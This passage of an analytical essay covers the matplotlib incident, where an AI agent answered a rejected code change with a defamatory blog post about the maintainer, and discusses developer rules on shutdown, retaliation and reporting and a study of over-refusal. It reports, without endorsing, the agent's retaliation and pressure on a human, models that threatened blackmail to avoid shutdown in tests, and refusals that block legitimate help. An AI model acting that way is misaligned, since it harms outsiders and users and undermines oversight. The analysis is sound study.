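Shambaugh closed the proposal. Matplotlib required a human who understood the code to take part in any new contribution, and the maintainers had set this task aside for beginners. Shambaugh later explained that he had spent longer writing up the task than he would have spent making the change, because the purpose was to teach new contributors. The maintainers also came to think that the speed gain was too unreliable to be worthwhile, so they would have rejected the code anyway.

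The agent replied with a link to a blog post it had written about Shambaugh, as Willison (2026) noted on 12 February. In about 1,100 words, the agent accused him of prejudice against AI and claimed that he was insecure and feared for his value as a programmer. It had searched his past work for signs of hypocrisy and looked up personal information about him. Shambaugh found that it presented invented details as fact. In a second post, the agent listed the lessons it had drawn, one of which was to fight back.

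The agent then apologised in the code discussion and in another blog post. But the attack stayed online, and the agent went on proposing changes to other projects. Shambaugh collected its public activity and found that it had worked day and night for 59 hours, publishing the attack eight hours in. This suggests that a program was running the account, though it can't show whether somebody told the program to attack him.

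The attack was retaliation for the rejection, and may also have been an attempt to pressure Shambaugh into accepting the code, which is how he interpreted it. The agent attacked an outsider while pursuing a task, and never turned against its user, the person who had set it up. People might react quite differently to a chatbot that retaliates against a customer who is insulting it.

### The operator's instructions

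The agent's operator let it run for six days after the attack, then came forward anonymously. In the statement that Shambaugh published, the operator called the project a social experiment to see whether an agent could contribute to scientific software. The agent's main instruction was to find bugs in science-related projects, fix them and propose the changes. The operator also told it to blog often about its work. When the agent reported a comment from someone, the operator usually told it to respond without asking.

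The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication. One sentence in the operator's statement reads "I did tell it what to say or how to respond", but the context suggests a missing "not". After the agent reported the negative reaction, the operator told it to act more professionally. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* quotes the operator's apology to Shambaugh, which applied only if the experiment had harmed him.

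The operator also released the file that defined the agent's personality. It described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and included instructions to have strong opinions and not to back down when right. One line read "Don't let humans or AI bully or intimidate you." The file contained no instruction to attack anyone, and it included a crude instruction to behave decently. But an agent with this file could easily treat a rejection as bullying.

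It is unclear who wrote the most combative lines. OpenClaw's default file encourages the agent to revise its own personality, and the operator said they did not know when the instruction not to back down had appeared. Shambaugh estimated a 75 percent chance that the agent acted without direction, a 20 percent chance that the operator ordered or approved the attack, and a 5 percent chance that a human posed as an AI. The operator's account is unverified, and the operator had an obvious reason to play down their own part.

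### Readers who sided with the agent

Before the operator came forward, Shambaugh estimated that about a quarter of the comments he had seen online sided with the agent. These comments appeared mostly where people had linked directly to the agent's post, and less where they had read his account or the full discussion of the code.

Moral typecasting could explain this, because the account people read first would have determined whom they saw as the victim. The agent's post presented the agent as a victim of discrimination and Shambaugh as a gatekeeper with power over a widely used library. Readers who accepted those roles would be expected to blame the agent less for hitting back and to feel less sympathy for Shambaugh. Those who began with Shambaugh's account instead read about a volunteer under attack by a machine that had investigated him.

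Some readers described the agent as a victim. One commenter on Shambaugh's blog used that word and argued that a human contributor would also have been angry about the wasted work. These readers may have felt that the agent had been treated unfairly, even if they didn't think it could suffer. Most of the children in the Robovie experiment similarly thought the robot should have had its turn in the game.

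However, the estimate is weak evidence for typecasting. Shambaugh was the target of the attack, and he was giving an impression rather than a count. Readers were also not randomly assigned to the two accounts, and people who share an AI agent's blog post may belong to communities that already like AI agents.

The accounts differed in content as well as order. The agent's post attributed the rejection to prejudice and left out the task's educational purpose. Readers who saw only that version had a reason to think the rejection unfair, so a theory of blame based on reasons would predict the same sympathy for the agent as typecasting does. The reactions would support typecasting only if readers still favoured the agent after learning what its post left out.

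"Siding with the agent" is also ambiguous, since a reader might believe that maintainers should judge code on its merits and still be appalled by the personal attack. Some comments may not have come from people. At least one comment on Shambaugh's blog was presented as written by another OpenClaw agent and posted by its owner, and it sided with Shambaugh.

### Looking for a responsible human

Other commenters focused more on the operator than on the agent. After the operator's statement appeared, one reader on Shambaugh's blog compared the operator to someone who pulls a trigger without looking and denies responsibility for what the bullet hits. Another compared the operator to someone who leaves a gun where a monkey can find it. The readers attributed different amounts of control to the agent, but both blamed the operator. Their comments fit Stuart and Kneer's suggestion that people look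 for someone who can properly answer for a harm, though a handful of remarks can't show how common the reaction was.

Shambaugh argues that whether the operator ordered the attack matters less than people think, because easy, untraceable harassment is dangerous either way. That is reasonable if the aim is to prevent harm, but the operator's role matters a great deal for interpreting moral judgments. If the operator wrote or approved the attack, readers who condemned "the agent" were condemning a person's use of a tool. For the first several days, people judged the attack without knowing who was responsible for it. A reader of Schneier (2026), *Malicious AI*, also objected that nobody could call the agent autonomous without seeing its instructions.

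*No One to Blame* (2026) treats the quarter of comments that favoured the agent as a sign of displaced accountability, meaning that responsibility had shifted away from where it belonged. The comments may not support this, because a person can think that Shambaugh was wrong to reject the code and still hold the operator responsible for the attack. Settling this would require asking readers to divide the blame among the agent, the operator and the makers of the software.

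Responsibility is easier to assign when a company's staff decide whether to contact the police, as OpenAI's did before the Tumbler Ridge shooting. People who criticise the staff for not contacting the police may still oppose a model that contacts them on its own initiative.

The news site Ars Technica covered the attack in a story that included quotations attributed to Shambaugh that an AI tool had made up. The site withdrew the story, and its reporter apologised and took responsibility. Shambaugh observed that the more than 1,300 people who commented on the site's statement knew whom to be unhappy with. As in the attack itself, an AI system had produced falsehoods about him, but this time a named journalist and a publisher could be held responsible.

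### Selection and media coverage

The matplotlib case includes things that experiments leave out. The attack could have damaged a real person's reputation, and both sides tried to win over the public. Shambaugh spent hours on the day of the attack writing his first post because he wanted to establish a strong counter-narrative before the agent's version spread. Readers chose which account to believe, whereas participants in a vignette experiment normally receive one agreed set of facts.

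But incidents reach the public because they are unusual. The same agent proposed changes to many projects, and Shambaugh knew of no other attack by it. People who learn about AI agents mainly from news of such incidents may overestimate how often agents retaliate, and the experiments on moral spillover suggest that one agent's misconduct can lower people's opinion of other agents.

The Wall Street Journal's headline described bots that had started "bullying humans". Gizmodo's *It's Probably a Bit Much to Say This AI Agent Cyberbullied* objected to this framing and pointed out that some of the agent's other posts were templates with unfilled blanks, such as a sentence about what it had learned that day with a bracketed gap for the topic. Readers who picture a bully will probably attribute more intention to the agent than readers who picture a program filling in a form. In the experiments on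 machines, perceived intention strongly affected how wrong people thought an act was.

Shambaugh framed the attack dramatically, comparing it to tests at Anthropic in which models had threatened to reveal extramarital affairs to avoid being shut down, although he noted that the company had called those scenarios contrived. The Internet Governance Project's *Did an AI Application Really Bully a Human* (2026) argues that safety researchers have an incentive to find evidence of dangerous autonomy, because such evidence attracts attention and funding. The incentive is real, but it doesn't show that any particular account is false. The agent's posts and the record of its activity were public, so others could check much of what Shambaugh reported.

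Shambaugh limited his estimate of a quarter to the comments he had seen. The Decoder reported it as roughly a quarter of the people who had commented on the controversy, which sounds like a finding about public opinion but rests on the same informal impression.

Researchers could test whether the order of the two original posts matters by having every participant read both in random order and rate the agent, the operator and Shambaugh after each one. Half the participants could be told that the attacker was a human beginner whose code Shambaugh had rejected under a different rule. This comparison would be valid only if participants considered the two rejections equally unfair.

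## Whether public judgments limit what developers can deploy

A short file defined the personality of the agent that attacked Shambaugh. Large developers write much longer documents about how their models should behave, and they publish their reasons. Those explanations help show whether developers restrict protective behaviour because the public dislikes it or for other reasons.

### What developers permit

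The table compares the rules in *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which Anthropic uses to train its general-purpose Claude models, with those in the 27 October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec*.

| Situation | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| A harmful request | Claude may decline, but should not assume bad intent on thin evidence | The model must decline some dangerous requests, but should otherwise assume good intentions |
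| Explaining a refusal | Claude must be open about declining, but need not give its reasons | The model should make clear when it isn't fully complying, without preaching |
| Shutdown | Claude may object, but may not resist through deception, sabotage or escape | The model may not pursue self-preservation or try to evade shutdown |
| Abuse by a user | Claude may set boundaries | The model may not insult or harass the user by default |
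| Danger to someone else | Claude may refuse to help and mention emergency services, but for now may not report misconduct to outsiders without authorisation | The model may express concern and suggest emergency services, but may not act outside the conversation |

Neither company permits its models to retaliate. Retaliation, such as insulting an abusive user or deleting their file, harms the user, whereas setting a boundary withholds something from them. Both companies also allow a model to refuse to take part in harm but leave it little room to prevent harm by other means. OpenAI bars its models from adopting the goal of enforcing law or morality, for example through whistleblowing or vigilantism.

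Participants in Zheng and colleagues' study preferred partial answers that weren't identified as partial over open refusals. Anthropic's rule on openness doesn't allow Claude to give such answers. Anthropic considers a deliberately weakened answer dishonest if Claude presents it as its best effort.

In September 2026, Microsoft published a draft of Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* for the models it develops itself. The draft bars these models from resisting shutdown or hiding their reasoning, according to Bishop's *Microsoft floats rules for its AI models as industry weighs slowdown* (2026). THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026) adds that a model must fail at a task rather than work around the rules, and that human control ranks above capability, autonomy and finishing the task. A model following the draft could refuse a user, but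 it could not break a rule even to protect someone. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training and planned to use a revised version from 2027.

A rule against retaliation doesn't guarantee that a model will never retaliate, because models don't always follow their developers' rules. *SpecEval* (2025) describes an audit of 16 models from six developers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored an average of 84 percent against an earlier version of Claude's constitution, and GPT-4.1 scored 79 percent against OpenAI's rules. OpenAI's models did comparatively well at avoiding judgmental refusals. The models tested are now old.

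### The reasons developers give

Anthropic bases its rule about shutdown mainly on the possibility of error. Because training is imperfect, a model could have harmful values or mistaken beliefs without realising it, so people need to be able to correct it. Anthropic also wants people to be able to trust Claude on the evidence they have, even when Claude has better evidence. This kind of trust differs from popularity, because people could like a model without having good reason to trust it.

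Anthropic gives three reasons for its rule against Claude reporting misconduct on its own initiative: Claude's judgment isn't good enough yet, mistakes could do great harm, and society has not adapted to AI systems that do this. Only the last has much to do with public attitudes, and it also concerns practical matters, such as whether anyone is ready to receive and check such reports. Anthropic accepts that the rule can make Claude behave less well than an exemplary human professional would.

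Anthropic wants Claude to consider the legal, financial and reputational harm that its behaviour could cause the company. OpenAI lists protection from legal and reputational harm among its general aims, because it needs to keep its "license to operate". Public reaction is therefore one reason for the companies' rules as a whole, but neither company uses it to justify its rule on shutdown.

The public can also influence the rules more directly. OpenAI says in *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) that it made changes after outside feedback, including early results from pilot studies in which about 1,000 people reviewed model behaviour and proposed rules. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) presents public involvement as an aim in itself, since the company wants people to help shape AI as well as use it. Microsoft asked for comments on its draft code of conduct, according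 to Woollacott's *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development* (2026). But the reason MediaPost's *Microsoft Releases AI Code Of Conduct Draft* (2026) quotes for the draft is the difficulty of containing and controlling AI that surpasses humans at most tasks.

A change in public opinion would affect some of these reasons more than others. If surveys showed that people enjoyed watching chatbots evade shutdown, the case against allowing it would be just as strong, because a model with bad values would still be dangerous. If people came to accept reports by AI systems, and the police had a reliable way to check them, one of Anthropic's three reasons against unauthorised reporting would no longer apply, but the other two would remain until models made fewer mistakes.

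### The constraint argument

The argument that public opinion limits protective behaviour has three premises and a conclusion:

1. People judge protective acts more harshly when an AI system performs them than when a human does.
2. Harsh judgment costs developers trust or customers.
3. Developers must avoid that cost.
4. Therefore, some protective acts are unavailable to developers.

Whether people judge AI more harshly than humans depends on the act. Participants were less accepting of a robot that fought back than of a human who did the same, but they blamed machines less than a human pilot for cancelling a missile strike. No experiment appears to have made this comparison for chatbot refusals or reports to the police.

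The comparison with humans may also be the wrong one, because the developer is choosing between a chatbot that reports a stalker and one that doesn't. People might judge the chatbot's report more harshly than a therapist's, but think even worse of a chatbot that did nothing. The double standard would then give the developer no reason to prefer inaction. The developer could also lose customers without any double standard, if people objected just as strongly to a human reading private conversations as to a machine doing so. The argument would be stronger if its first premise were that people think worse of an AI system that performs a protective act than of one that doesn't.

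Kireyev found that refusals sometimes drive users away from a conversation, which is some evidence that disapproval has consequences for developers. But users who leave a conversation may not cancel their subscription, and the overall effect depends on how often models refuse. If a refusal makes users 10 percentage points less likely to continue, and 1 conversation in 100 includes a refusal, the overall continuation rate falls by only 0.1 percentage points.

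AI systems report users to the police much less often than they refuse requests, so any loss of customers would come mainly from people who heard about a report and worried about their own conversations. If moral spillover extends to unpopular protective acts, so that one system's act also lowers people's opinion of other developers' systems, the developer responsible will bear only part of the damage and have less incentive to avoid such acts.

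The argument is weakest where it claims that developers must avoid public disapproval, because they already accept it. Chatbot Arena users rarely vote for ethical refusals, yet models still refuse most harmful requests. OpenAI also refers some users to the police, although many people dislike the monitoring that makes this possible.

Public disapproval therefore seems to discourage developers from deploying AI systems that act against users, without ruling it out. Developers will accept disapproval when a protective act prevents serious harm or keeps them out of court, but they have little reason to accept it so that a chatbot can insult a rude customer. Governments can also change these incentives. If the law required companies to report credible threats, a developer that stayed silent to please its users could face a penalty.

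### Objections and replies

People's judgments may change as they get used to AI systems or as developers find better wording. People seem to find refusals more appropriate when they come with an explanation, so developers can avoid some of the disapproval. The evidence on familiarity is much weaker, because nobody has followed the same people's judgments of protective behaviour over several years. Someone who thinks public judgments do constrain developers could reply that wording helps most with mild acts. A tactful message won't do much for a person who has lost a job because of a mistaken police report. Familiarity could also make people less tolerant, for example if they learned how much of their conversations a company can read.

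The public also condemns inaction. The support for mandatory reporting in The Logic's survey is strong evidence that developers can't avoid criticism by keeping their models passive. However, respondents supported a duty on companies, which human staff could carry out, and they may not want a model to contact the police by itself. Developers might satisfy both concerns by having software flag conversations and people decide what to do, but this would still involve monitoring.

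Behaviour that people dislike can also be right. A stalker's low rating of a refusal is no evidence that the chatbot should have helped him. Experiments on sycophancy suggest that even users with ordinary motives may prefer worse advice. A defender of the constraint argument can answer that it concerns what developers can sell rather than what is right. A model protects no one if people won't use it, and users who leave may choose a less careful competitor. This answer has some force, but it is a reason to find a form of protection that users will tolerate rather than to abandon protection whenever ratings fall.

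Finally, safety may be reason enough to forbid retaliation, whatever people think of it. A model that punishes users could be wrong about who started a dispute, and someone could provoke it deliberately. Someone who thinks public judgments limit deployment might reply that public opinion may also be a sufficient reason, in which case it would still rule out retaliation if the safety concerns went away. The ban alone can't show which reason matters more, because both support it.

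Cases where public opinion and safety conflict are more informative. Users dislike moral refusals, but there are safety reasons for them, and developers permit them. Many people seem to want companies to report planned violence, but Anthropic and OpenAI don't let their models report it on their own, partly because of the risk of error. Both cases suggest that public opinion isn't the main limit on what developers deploy. The second is weaker evidence, because people who want companies to report planned violence may agree that models shouldn't do it alone.

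### Refusals that protect an unjust rule

Developers can also be too willing to accept the downsides of refusing. In *Blind Refusal*, Pattison, Manuali and Lazar (2026) tested whether language models refuse to help people break rules that don't deserve obedience. Their examples include a housing policy that discriminates against families and a workplace rule that an employer changed retroactively. In such cases, a refusal may protect only the person who imposed the rule.

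The researchers sorted the reasons for breaking a rule into four groups. The authority might be illegitimate, the rule might be unjust or absurd, someone might be applying a sound rule unfairly, or the user might have a good reason for an exception. In a control group of cases, the rules were fair and deserved compliance. They crossed these groups with 19 kinds of authority, from national governments and military commanders to landlords and clubs.

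A language model wrote the requests, and automated checks filtered them. One check removed cases where the proposed method, such as forgery, would give a model a separate reason to refuse. Another kept only cases where a reasonable, politically moderate person would immediately see the injustice. After human review, the dataset contained 1,290 cases. The researchers gave them to 18 model configurations from seven families, including Claude 4.6 and GPT-5.4. A language model then classified each response as help, a hard refusal or a deflection.

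Models refused 75.4 percent of requests to get around rules that did not deserve compliance, and 59.6 percent of those that raised no separate safety concern. In 57.5 percent of responses, the model addressed why the rule might not deserve obedience, but this often made no difference to whether it helped. In one case, two models received the same request from a journalist working under authoritarian censorship, and one gave useful advice while the other refused.

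The figures don't show that the public would condemn three quarters of these refusals. Pattison and colleagues did not ask a sample of people to judge the responses, and the check for obvious injustice used a language model to estimate what a reasonable observer would think. The requests also had to be for help breaking the rule, rather than challenging it. Telling an employee how to appeal would probably not have counted as helping, although many people might consider it good advice in that case, where an appeal would be much more useful than it would be to the journalist.

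In a post about the study, Philosophy of Computing's *Blind Refusal*, the researchers argue that developers should train models to have "real moral character" instead of making them obey anything that looks like a rule. Anthropic partly agrees, since it warns that refusing is never automatically safe. But a model with more moral discretion has more chances to misjudge. The researchers made sure that a careful reader could tell from each request whether the rule deserved to be obeyed, but outside an experiment a model often has only the user's word. A man under a restraining order, for example, may sincerely insist that the court treated him unjustly.

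### A user who wants to find a former partner

Suppose a man asks an assistant to find out where his former partner has moved. She has blocked his number, and he says he wants to "talk properly". When the assistant declines, he says she has some of his belongings, claims that a police officer approved the search, and then threatens to cancel his subscription. Finally, he writes that he will wait outside her office on Friday and make her regret leaving.

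The assistant should refuse well before the last message, because the woman has already made clear that she doesn't want contact. Helping him could expose her to serious harm, and none of his later messages gives the assistant a reliable reason to reconsider. But his last message may be a threat, and refusing to search for her address won't stop him from going to her office.

The table compares five possible responses. The judgments are predictions, since no study has tested this example.

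| Response | Likely public judgment | Strength of evidence | Cost if the man is harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing without a reason | Acceptable but unhelpful | Moderate for refusals of harmful requests, though participants only pretended to have bad motives | Small: he gets no help and doesn't know why |
| Refusing with a reason | More acceptable | Moderate, from the same experiment | Small, though he may feel accused |
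| Ending the chat | Probably acceptable after repeated pressure or threats | Weak: people have rated replies to abuse, but not this response to a stalker | Moderate if he is distressed and has nobody else to talk to |
| Warning the woman | Probably divided | Very weak: the closest studies show robots physically defending someone | Large: he loses his privacy and she is frightened without cause |
| Alerting the police | Probably favourable if the threat seems credible, but much less so if it is vague | Weak: surveys have asked about reporting by companies | Very large: he could face an investigation or lose his job |

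If the man is dangerous, a warning or a police report could save the woman's life. A refusal keeps the address from him but leaves her unaware of the threat. Ending the chat also removes any chance to calm him down, and Anthropic tells the Claude models that can end abusive conversations not to do so when someone may be at imminent risk.

False alarms would be common even with accurate software, because few people who write about a former partner are planning violence. Suppose a company checks a million such conversations, and 100 of the users are dangerous. If its software catches 90 of them and wrongly flags only 0.1 percent of the others, it will flag about 1,000 harmless people. The share of flagged users who are dangerous is then:

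90 / (90 + 1,000) ≈ 8 percent

These numbers are invented, but they show why a company shouldn't let its software call the police automatically. Human reviewers could dismiss many of the false alarms, though they would have to read many private conversations.

Another problem with warning the woman is that the assistant may have to search for the same personal information it has just refused to give the man. If he could see the results or watch the assistant work, he could learn where she lives. He might also pose as someone else and invent a threat to get the assistant to contact her on his behalf. A stalker could similarly exploit automatic police reports by framing his former partner as the dangerous one.

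Refusals can also harm innocent users. A woman hiding from a violent former partner might ask where he lives so that she can avoid the area. Her request would look much like one from him asking where she lives, and the assistant might be unable to tell them apart. It could refuse to find the address without accusing her, and suggest a domestic violence service that can help her plan safely. If she instead asked how to change her locks despite a landlord's rule against it, refusing would leave her in danger for the sake of that rule.

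Under their developers' rules, neither Claude nor OpenAI's models should contact the woman or the police on their own initiative. They can refuse, explain why, and urge the man to stay away from her. Company staff can still contact the police after reviewing the conversation. The staff would have to judge whether the message about Friday was a real threat or an angry remark, and they could mistake either one for the other.
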